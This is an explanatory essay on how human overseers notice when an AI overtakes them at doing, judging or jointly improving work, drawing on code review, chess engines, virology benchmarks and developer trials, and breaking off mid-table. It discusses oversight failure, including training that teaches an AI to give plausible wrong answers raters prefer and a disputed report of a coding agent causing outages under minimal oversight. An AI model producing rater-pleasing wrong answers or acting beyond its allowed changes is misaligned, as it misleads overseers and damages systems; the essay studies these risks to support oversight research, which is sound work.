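# How Human Overseers Notice When an AI Has Overtaken Them

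## What it means for an AI to overtake the person overseeing it

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, reviews, corrects or approves the system's work on some task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task, including risks that the human introduces by intervening. AI systems improve from version to version, while the people who check them stay roughly as good as they were. A crossover happens when the AI becomes better than its overseer at a stated task, by a stated measure. The task may be the work itself or the checking. Reviews can go on as before after a crossover, with nothing in the daily routine to show that it has happened.

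Code review is a simple example of oversight. A programmer or an AI submits a proposed software change, called a "pull request", and a reviewer checks it for faults before it becomes part of the product. The reviewer then approves the change, rejects it or rewrites part of it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an AI reviewer checks nearly every pull request for bugs, but according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), approval is "still a human call". A human decision that goes against the AI's output, such as rejecting a change the AI wrote, is an override.

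All of this assumes that the reviewer can tell good work from bad. If a reviewer approves 95% of sound changes and also 95% of faulty ones, an approval gives no information about whether a change is sound, however careful the comments look. The review is useful only to the extent that the reviewer approves sound changes more often than faulty ones.

Recall and precision measure how well a reviewer finds faults. Recall is the share of all real faults that the reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's reported faults that are real. If a week's changes contain ten faults and the reviewer reports eight, of which six are real, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. To calculate either number, testers need an answer key, a record of the correct answers that they use to score both the person and the AI. One way to get a key is to use planted errors, which are known faults added to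 the work to see who finds them.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem of overseeing a more capable system in industrial plants. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. The controller decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, so nobody can follow its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, but if human judgement was too poor for the task, it is unclear which results the operator should accept. Bainbridge called this monitoring role "an impossible task". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, arguing that the law relies on humans to monitor systems meant to improve on human performance.

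A crossover is different from people ceasing to check the AI's work, though the two are easy to confuse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents to popular open-source projects and found recorded human participation in the review of 15.9% of them (some maintainers may have read the rest without leaving a comment). A reviewer who has stopped reading may still be the better judge. The volume of changes can defeat oversight well before any crossover. The remedy is then more reviewing time or fewer changes, neither of which would help a reviewer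 who reads everything and can't see the faults.

### Three crossovers

"Better than the overseer" can mean three things, and each needs its own comparison.

- **Crossover in doing:** the AI working alone does the task better than the person working alone.
- **Crossover in judging:** the AI finds faults in finished work better than the person does.
- **Crossover in joint work:** the person's corrections no longer improve on the AI's output left as it is.

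The table describes three hypothetical software teams, each with one reviewer and one AI. The three columns about writing give the percentage of changes that work, and the two about faults give percentage recall on the same set of faulty code.

| Team | Person writes | AI writes | AI writes, person corrects | Faults the person finds | Faults the AI finds | Crossover so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
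| Ash | 70 | 80 | 88 | 60 | 40 | in doing only |
| Birch | 85 | 75 | 82 | 45 | 65 | in judging only |
| Cedar | 85 | 75 | 74 | 60 | 40 | in joint work only |

Team Ash is probably the most familiar case. The AI writes better code than the reviewer could, but the reviewer still catches enough of its mistakes to be useful, because checking code can be easier than writing it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) notes that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only a few well-aimed tests. The paper describes an AI reviewer, but the same asymmetry helps human reviewers.

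Team Cedar's reviewer writes better code than the AI and finds more faults, yet the reviewer's corrections do harm. Of every 100 changes the AI writes, 25 are faulty. The reviewer spots 15 of these and fixes nine, but also "corrects" a number of sound changes and breaks ten of them. This leaves 74 sound changes, down from 75. The cause is the reviewer's low precision, which a test of recall alone would not detect.

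In real cases, too, the crossovers happen at different times, and in chess they were years apart. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller example. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills. The researchers used a design called sandwiching, which means picking a task where the model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, some from specialist exams and some about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. The typical participant working alone did worse than the model, so the crossover in doing had already happened. The crossover in joint work had not, because when the same participants could question the model in a chat before answering, they beat the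 model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36.

That was a 2022 model, and the larger body of evidence is less favorable to the human partner. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, distinguishes augmentation, where a person and an AI together beat the person alone, from synergy, where they also beat the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. The pair beat the person alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

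Neither figure directly measures the crossover in joint work, because the human was sometimes the better party. The closest result comes from the 2024 analysis, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises. When the AI was better alone, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's own, and when the person was better alone, the pair did better than either alone. A crossover in doing is therefore a reason to suspect one in joint work, but the sandwiching experiment shows that it isn't proof.

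Overseers can miss the point at which an AI overtakes them because what they notice in daily work is augmentation, meaning that they do better with the tool than without it. That can stay true long after their corrections have stopped helping. Vaccaro and colleagues found the largest gains over the unaided person where the AI was the stronger party. In joint work, only a comparison with the AI's unedited output can reveal that the AI has overtaken the person, and most of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected had no AI-only condition.

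### Which task, which people, which measure

Whether an AI has overtaken its reviewers depends on which reviewers it is compared with. Bowman and colleagues had five participants for each set of questions, and in both groups one person was far ahead of the rest. That person scored 84% unaided on the exam questions, against 57% for the other four, and 89% on the timed reading, against 49%. Both of these people also outscored the model's best result, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis because the design required people weaker than the model. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a company that did the same would conclude that the AI had overtaken its staff while one in five of them was still ahead of it. An AI may pass the median overseer long before it passes the best one, and in the meantime it may be sensible to change who does the overseeing.

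The mix of cases matters as much. Suppose an AI reviewer judges 95% of routine changes correctly and a person judges 92% correctly, but on rare, dangerous changes the AI is right only 50% of the time and the person 80%. If one change in a hundred is rare and dangerous, the AI leads overall by about 94.6% to 91.9%, even though it does worse on the changes for which the team most needs a reviewer.

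The choice of test cases can also bias a comparison between an AI and a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. Claude models proposed a next step based on the work up to that moment, and another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it chose moments where the human's decision had room for improvement. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the models improved, but a score above 50% on this test is not evidence that they have overtaken the researchers.

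Weather forecasting shows how much a comparison can depend on the measure, although the comparison there is between AI and physics-based models and involves no human overseer. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored three AI models and one physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model tended to do best on a score that counted only the occasions when a record was actually broken. The AI models generally did better on weighted scores that also penalised false alarms. The AI models predicted extremes too rarely and the physics-based model raised more false alarms, so the ranking depended on which mistake the score penalised more. AI does not trail on extremes in general, since *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) found that AI did better even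 on record heat when the forecasts were probabilistic. The same difficulty arises in code review. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall in their AI reviewer to avoid false alarms, so a team that compared recall alone would underrate it.

### Recognition lag

People accept a crossover at some date, which need not be the date when it happened. The difference is the recognition lag:

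recognition lag = recognition date − crossover date

The lag is positive if the overseers noticed late and negative if they declared the AI ahead before it was. If the crossover never comes, the lag is undefined and the declaration was wrong.

To work out afterwards when an AI overtook its overseers, testers need old cases, the overseers' original decisions on them, an answer key and the versions of the AI that existed at the time. They run each version on the cases and look for the first one that beats the overseers. This gives a range of dates. If the January version does worse than the overseers and the April version does better, the crossover happened between January and April, and a team that changed its oversight rules in November did so seven to ten months after the crossover.

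Running today's AI on past cases is easier, but it doesn't measure the same thing. Anthropic did this with its automated reviewer, which detected about one in three of the bugs that had caused earlier claude.ai incidents. This shows that the tool finds faults that very good engineers missed, but not when, or even whether, it overtook them at reviewing. The engineers had missed every bug on the list, so their recall on it was zero by construction, and the list excludes faults they caught that the tool might have missed. Trębacz and colleagues had the opposite problem because their test set contained only faults that people had already identified, so the AI could get no credit for finding new ones.

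Establishing the recognition date requires a written record, such as a survey, a memo or a change of rules. The same article reports that many Anthropic staff believed Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. This dates a belief about how well Claude writes code, and the belief is an untested impression.

A change in oversight rules shows that people recognized an AI had overtaken them only if they recorded that as the reason for the change. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product entirely with AI-written code and did not require human review of the changes. The agents produced far more than people could read, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The decision may have been a good one, but it doesn't show that the team had found the AI to be the better reviewer.

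### The two costs

When an AI has passed its overseer at both doing and judging the work, noticing late leaves a weaker judge correcting a stronger worker, and some of the corrections will make good work worse. Noticing late can do harm even where the person is still better than the AI. Team Cedar has reached only the crossover in joint work, and until somebody notices, the team loses one working change in every hundred to the reviewer's corrections, plus the reviewer's time. The damage can go further where developers train the AI on human ratings, because this training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If raters consistently prefer a plausible wrong answer to a correct one that they can't follow, the AI learns to produce the plausible wrong answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) states that once AI systems surpass human abilities, people can no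 longer reliably evaluate and train them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable oversight despite systematic human errors as a research frontier.

Anthropic describes an experiment that gives some idea of the size of the loss, using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The experiment measured the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers spent about a week on ways for the weak model to supervise the strong one, and recovered roughly 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents working on the same problem recovered 97%, so the loss isn't inevitable, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

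A team that decides too early that its AI has overtaken its reviewer removes a check that still works. If team Ash dropped the review because its AI writes better code than its reviewer, working changes would fall from 88 to 80 in every hundred. The team would be right that the AI writes better code, but it should have looked for the point at which review stops increasing the number of working changes.

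Each mistake has a matching habit of mind. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) defines these habits by how much weight people give the AI's information relative to their own. Automation bias means giving an automated system's advice more weight than its accuracy deserves, and automation neglect means giving it less. Presumably, neglect makes overseers slower to recognize that an AI has overtaken them, and bias makes them quicker.

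Amazon may be a real case of removing a check too early, though the facts are disputed. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro triggered outages at the company's cloud division, AWS, after engineers let it make changes with minimal oversight. The Decoder reports that Amazon then restored a check by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. In The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, AWS instead blamed an engineer's overly broad access permissions, and Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson also disputed the account of the new review rule. None of these reports gives a score for Kiro or for the engineers who would have reviewed its work, so it is unknown whether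 a reviewer would have stopped the change.

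## What chess shows about which crossover to test for

People and chess programs have played each other in public for decades, and every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. This makes it possible to put rough dates on the crossovers and to compare them with what strong players believed at the time. The AI here is an "engine", a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. Elo ratings put people and engines on roughly the same scale, and the difference d between two ratings predicts the weaker side's average score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw 0.5:

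expected score of the weaker side = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A player rated 100 points below the opponent should therefore score about 36%. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) gives 2500 to a little over 2800 as the typical rating range for grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title.

### When engines became the better players

At a press conference in January 1988, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, answered "No way" when asked whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later, the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. By the summer of 1990, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), Deep Thought had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters.

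Kasparov was just as sure about his own prospects. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" he told a French magazine in 1989, in an interview translated in Winter's *Chess and Computers*. He cited intuition and imagination, and asked whether the interviewer could picture a machine writing a novel. That October he won both games of an exhibition match against an experimental version of Deep Thought. According to *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989), he then predicted that machines could beat strong grandmasters in two or three years. His two wins were sound evidence that Deep Thought was weaker than he was, but poor evidence about how it compared with other grandmasters, since it was already roughly level with the weaker ones.

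Deep Thought's builders erred in the other direction. They expected its successor to start playing in 1992 and thought it might well be stronger than Kasparov. That successor, IBM's Deep Blue, lost to him 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in 1997.

The 1997 result disproved the "never", but it did not settle who was stronger. Kasparov still led 6.5 to 5.5 over the two matches (ChessBase, *Garry Kasparov begs to differ*), and IBM soon dismantled the machine, so nobody could test it again. Vladimir Kramnik, who took the title from Kasparov in 2000, writes in his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) that he is "absolutely convinced" that Kasparov was still much the stronger player and lost because his nerves failed him.

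Six games are too few to tell which player is stronger. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. A player 100 rating points weaker would still win about one such match in ten. The table applies the equal-strength calculation to the best-known matches between leading grandmasters and engines. The last column gives the chance that an engine only as strong as its opponent would do at least as well as the actual engine did.

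| Year | Match | Human–engine score | Chance if the two were equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | Kasparov v Deep Blue | 2.5–3.5 | 39% |
| 2002 | Kramnik v Deep Fritz | 4–4 | 60% |
| 2003 | Kasparov v Deep Junior | 3–3 | 61% |
| 2003 | Kasparov v Fritz | 2–2 | 64% |
| 2005 | Adams v Hydra | 0.5–5.5 | 0.3% |
| 2006 | Kramnik v Deep Fritz | 2–4 | 19% |

Only the 2005 result is hard to attribute to luck, and it came against Michael Adams, a top-ten player who was never world champion. The crossover in doing, measured against the world champion, probably happened between 1997 and 2006, but these matches can't date it more precisely.

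Kramnik changed his mind in steps. In 2002 he was leading his match against Deep Fritz when he blundered a piece in the fifth game. The match ended in a draw, and afterward he thought it was still an open question who was better. After his loss in 2006 he thought a person could still beat a top program, though with difficulty. By about 2010 he thought a person had no chance. He gave these dates in 2018, so he may have remembered the steps as neater than they were.

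His defence of Kasparov raises the question of whether lapses should count in comparisons like this. It seems clear that they should, because an overseer who would outperform the AI if they were never tired or nervous is not outperforming it in practice. Regan and colleagues analyzed about 700,000 moves from human tournaments. In positions of equal value, players scored 2–3% less when it was their turn to move than when it was their opponent's, apparently because the player to move has the first chance to blunder. The effect was absent in games between engines.

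Vasily Smyslov, a world champion of the 1950s, changed his mind for a different reason. In 1963 he had argued on Moscow television that a machine could not play better chess than a man. In April 2004, in remarks that Winter also reproduces, he said he had checked one of his favorite games with a computer and found "one mistake after another". He concluded that "the computer can outdo anyone now". Computers' most recent matches against Kasparov and Kramnik had all been drawn, so his claim about playing strength was slightly stronger than the results supported. He was impressed by the engine's ability to find faults in finished work, which is evidence about judging.

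Engines had been useful for finding faults long before that. Kramnik, who helped Kasparov prepare for the 1995 title match, recalls that the programs were still quite weak players but caught blunders in the two men's analysis. So two years before an engine beat Kasparov in a match, engines were already finding short tactical oversights that he had missed. But engines of the early and mid-1990s were poor at closed positions, long-term sacrifices and many endgames, according to Müller and Schaeffer. The crossover in judging must have come at different times for different kinds of fault. Dating it properly would require scoring humans and engines on the same set of faulty moves, and neither Kramnik nor Smyslov had such a set.

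### Using a later engine to grade old games

One way to date a crossover afterwards is to run each old version of an AI on old cases. Deep Blue can't be tested this way because it no longer exists, but a stronger engine can grade each move in its surviving games. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) developed ratings of this kind, which depend on the quality of the moves rather than on who won. Ideally, the grading engine should be so much stronger than the players that it can serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide.

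For each position i, the judge estimates the value v of the best move and the value v′ of the move the player chose, both measured in pawns. The average error over N positions is

average error = (1/N) × Σ (vᵢ − v′ᵢ)

If the best move is worth +0.40 and the player's move +0.25, the error is 0.15. A six-game match gives only six results but several hundred graded moves, so the method can get much more information from a few games.

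The result of comparing engines by their moves depends heavily on the judge. Before his first match with Deep Fritz, Kramnik ran Fritz on a laptop through the 1997 games between Kasparov and Deep Blue, and was shocked that it seemed to play better than Deep Blue. In positions that called for deep calculation, the two engines chose the same move nine times out of ten. Elsewhere he usually thought Fritz's move was slightly better, which made him more puzzled that Kasparov had lost. But the test was informal, since Kramnik compared the moves himself and Fritz was one of the contestants.

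ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* reports a common complaint about an earlier study that graded world champions with Crafty, an engine rated only about 2620. The complaint was that an engine weaker than the players will mark some of their best moves as errors because it doesn't search far enough ahead to evaluate them correctly.

### Whether a person still improves the engine

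In 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player may consult an engine during the game. He drew the first match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without engines a month earlier. "Freestyle" events allowed any combination of people and engines. Players call a team that combines the two a "centaur". After centaurs beat the strongest machines in a 2005 tournament, Kasparov called the combination of human strategy and computer tactics "overwhelming", and the idea that a person with an engine beats an engine alone became well known.

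Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tested the idea by grading moves. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* draws on 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each, including 850 from the eight main freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008. For comparison, he took 849 performances by engines alone from the same years, half from computer championships and half from CEGT, a website that runs long matches between engines.

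In an earlier version of the study the judge was the engine Rybka 3. Many of the freestyle teams had used older versions of Rybka, so the judge may have favored moves that resembled its own. Regan therefore redid the work with Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, of which only an ancestor had existed when the teams were playing. He used three measures:

- how often the player chose the judge's first choice
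- the average error
- the average error scaled to how far ahead or behind the player was, because people make larger errors in lopsided positions

On the first measure, freestyle teams took eight of the top ten places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they did slightly worse than the engines. The CEGT engines did best on those, but they had two hours for the first 40 moves alone, while the freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move.

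A team can agree with the judge more often without making smaller errors if it plays different kinds of positions, which is how Regan and colleagues explained the freestyle teams' results in 2014. In a "forcing" position, only one move avoids disaster, and any strong player will find it and match the judge. A quiet position may have several moves of nearly equal value, so a player who picks the judge's second choice fails to match the judge but gives up almost nothing. The researchers' statistical model predicted that a hypothetical player rated 3050 would match the judge 65.0% of the time in the freestyle teams' positions and 59.5% of the time in the engines' positions. The people had steered their games toward early crises, which raised their agreement with the judge whether or not they were playing better. The same thing could happen in other fields if a reviewer and an AI are each scored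 on agreement with an expert but receive different cases.

The model can also correct for the difficulty of the positions. With that correction, the freestyle finalists of 2007–08 had a rating of 3106 and the leading engines 2985, a gap that should give the teams about two-thirds of the points. Engines playing alone tend to prolong games, and when the researchers excluded moves after the 60th, the gap shrank to 56 rating points, or an expected score of 58%. These ratings are based on Rybka 3's evaluations, so they may again be biased toward the teams.

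Another objection is that the engine judging the moves was too weak. Regan's Stockfish 4 rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had, and the 2014 paper puts a slightly later Stockfish at the same depth near 2700. Regan replies that a net can still be used to compare how densely particles are spread in two bodies of water, even if most particles slip through it. That seems reasonable for large differences in quality, but it is less reassuring for differences as small as those between freestyle teams and engines.

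According to the paper, the teams had lost their advantage by 2013, because engines in a championship that year were rated 3083, close to the teams of 2007–08. But a team in 2013 would have had the new engines too, so this comparison shows how quickly engines improved. Finding the crossover in joint work requires comparing a team with engines from the same period.

A tournament in 2014 came closer to doing so. Nickel (2014) reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that after 18 of 29 rounds, the centaurs led the engines playing alone by 53.5 to 42.5. But the centaurs had White, which moves first and wins more often, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with the colors evenly split they would have led by about 54% to 46%, which could easily be chance. Against one private engine running on very powerful hardware, the centaurs won four games, lost four and drew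 22. Nickel points out that a person can compare several engines and look harder where they disagree, but that people also lose time operating the machines and make clerical mistakes.

Whether a person improves on an engine's play depends heavily on how long they have to think. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) summarizes a discussion among computer chess enthusiasts. At 30 or 60 seconds a game, people had added nothing for some time. At 90 minutes a game, the best human-engine teams were still ahead around 2008, but some participants thought they no longer were. At a day per move, people still helped. If this is right, the crossover in joint work has no single date, even for one game with fixed rules. The later evidence is thin. A forum post on the *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* shows an engine half a point ahead of the best centaurs late in the event, but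 warns that players may be listed under the wrong mode.

Who the person is also matters. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed 112 players through three kinds of tournament: conventional events, centaur events, and engine events, in which the engine plays by itself but a person chooses and tunes it. In 4,929 conventional games, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In 905 centaur games, the effect of chess skill almost disappeared. The engine's rating made no detectable difference either, presumably because everyone could get a very good one. Players whose record in earlier centaur games was one standard deviation stronger were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win, and that record was unrelated to ordinary chess skill.

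In these games centaurs played other centaurs, so the study compares people with one another and never with an engine left alone. It therefore can't show whether people were still adding something. Even if every person made the engine slightly worse, those who did the least damage would win most often and have the best records. The finding is more useful for choosing an overseer, because it suggests that the person who is best at the task may not be the best at working with the AI.

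### Correspondence chess today

Correspondence players have days for each move, and their international federation, the ICCF, lets them use engines. If people still add something anywhere in chess, it should be here. In 2016, Tim Chow wrote about an interview with a leading correspondence player and concluded that people did still add something.

Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, is much less hopeful, although he had just won the 32nd world championship. In 2017 he could still beat the reigning Russian champion with a new move he had prepared, which people and engines had both overlooked because it appears to lose a piece. After engines based on neural networks arrived, he won the world final with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn. He thinks people's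 main remaining hope is slow maneuvering in positions where the pawns are fixed. In a forum thread about his win, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one player argues that an engine is not much better after ten hours than after ten minutes, whereas a person can be.

The draws don't settle this, because when both sides have engines that almost never lose, a person with real insight and a person who just copies the engine's moves will both draw nearly every game. The Spectator explains that engine championships avoid the same problem by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions. A handicap also works. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that an engine playing without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in fast games. Likewise, if an AI in another field gets nearly everything right both with and without a reviewer,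 testers should look for harder cases before deciding that the reviewer adds nothing.

### Out-of-date evidence

*The New Chess World Champion* (December 2014) said that people still had "some breathing room" at Go, a board game that had long been hard for computers. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Professionals studied the games after they became public in January, saw weaknesses, and mostly expected Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, to beat the program in March 2016. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. AlphaGo won 4–1. The professionals may have judged the October version quite accurately, but the program kept improving in the five months before it played Lee.

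Beliefs about humans and computers playing together went out of date in the same way. In 2010 the logician Harvey Friedman remarked on how much better a person with a computer was than either alone. Chow (2010), in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, replied that the freestyle event behind this idea dated from 2005, two years before Rybka took the computer world championship, and that the human contribution "keeps shrinking". Even a recent result can come from games that began years earlier. One correspondence final that ended in June 2026 had started in August 2022 (KSzGK, *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final*, 2026).

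Before running a test, a team should write down which crossover it is looking for, on what task and with how much time per case. It should then compare the people it has now with the AI it uses now. In 2013, whether a chess engine was better than people depended on whether they played alone or with the engine, and on how much time they had. The engine was far better than any person playing alone. With a day for each move, a good human partner probably still improved the engine's play. At 90 minutes a game this was in dispute, and at a minute a game the person was no help. A correspondence player who considered only how the engine did against people playing alone would have stopped checking its moves too soon, and a player who relied on the 2005 freestyle results might have kept overruling it in fast games for years after this had stopped helping.

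## Why overseers' own estimates are a poor guide

Grandmasters misjudged when machines would beat them, although every game they played ended in a public result. Most overseers have less evidence. They see the AI's work and their own corrections, but they seldom learn how well they or the AI would have done alone. To tell whether the AI has overtaken them, they must compare their own accuracy with the AI's, and they can be wrong about both.

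### A lag of fourteen months in virology

*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a paper from the pandemic-prevention organization SecureBio, describes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a test of how well language models can help in the laboratory. Each question presents an experimental problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Sixty-eight virologists, with almost six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions based on their own work. After other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, 322 remained.

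SecureBio gave each virologist only questions from the areas they had named as their strongest. Virology is a broad field and few people know all its methods, so a low score could otherwise have reflected questions outside their expertise. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%, but on the whole test, so the two figures are not quite comparable. A fairer comparison uses only the questions each virologist answered, and on those o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. The images don't seem to explain the low human score, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert reference of 21.1% on the text-only questions in a later version of the test.

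SecureBio also ran older models on the test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to beat the median virologist. SecureBio published its results in April 2025, so the recognition lag was about 14 months.

That figure needs some care because the VCT did not exist in February 2024, so nobody could have detected the crossover by this measure when it happened. April 2025 is also when the testers knew, and working virologists may have found out much later. After the test, SecureBio asked some of the participants whether a model that matched their own performance would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. They all said they did not use language models in their work, although such a model almost certainly existed by then. The crossover was also in doing the task, which here meant answering written questions. It doesn't show that o3 was a reliable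 adviser, since it got more than half of the questions wrong.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The median answer was after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 had already matched that team by April 2025, so the median forecast was more than five years too late. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They also thought the answer mattered a great deal. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team.

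The experts may have overestimated virologists rather than underestimated AI. SecureBio itself was surprised by how rarely individual experts found the answer that a few of their colleagues had agreed on. A forecaster who assumes that a good virologist gets 60% of the questions right will date the crossover far too late, even if they judge the AI's abilities accurately.

### Errors in the other direction

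Virologists made a different mistake when predicting how much AI would help beginners. In a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results. "Superforecasters" are people with a record of accurate forecasts. The figures are median predictions of the share of novices who would complete all three tasks.

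| Who predicted | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate group, though there were only 17 of them, so the difference from the others could be chance. Most of their error came from expecting 30% of novices to succeed without AI, more than four times the true share. Their estimate of how much AI would add was about the same as the superforecasters'. Presumably people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. In both virology studies, then, misjudging what people can do could account for much of the error, and asking experts only about the AI would not reveal it.

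Software developers have misjudged even how much an AI was helping them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The researchers decided at random, task by task, whether the developer could use AI tools, and measured

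S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would reduce the time they took by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting an average reduction of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

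The developers could estimate time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which none of them could observe because nobody did the same task both ways. They reported the actual times themselves, one task at a time, without noticing that together these showed a slowdown. One possible reason is that some of them found working with AI less tiring, which is easy to mistake for working faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this contributed to the slowdown.

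This trial had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show when any of the three crossovers happened. But it does cast doubt on overseers' ability to judge whether they do better with the tool than without it, even though they might seem well placed to do so.

The developers' belief may since have come true. In a follow-up published in February, METR (2026) reported on 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, who worked with newer tools from August 2025. The ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates of the time saved unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour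 to $50). If AI was saving them time by early 2026, the developers who said so were right, but their feeling of being faster was no better as evidence than it had been a year earlier. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial accepts that the result should make him less confident when he feels that AI is speeding him up.

The follow-up also shows that waiting to measure unaided performance is risky. Once people are convinced that AI helps them, they become unwilling to work without it, so nobody can measure how they would do alone. A team that wants an unaided human score should collect it while its staff are still willing to provide one. Surveys are an easier alternative. When METR (2026) introduced one in May, it called surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, flawed mainly because respondents find complex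 quantitative questions hard to answer accurately.

### Forecasts that start from a score

People's estimates are better when they start from a published measurement. Epoch AI, a research organization, checked 421 people's predictions about AI progress in 2025. The survey listed the best score on each benchmark at the time. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

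| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
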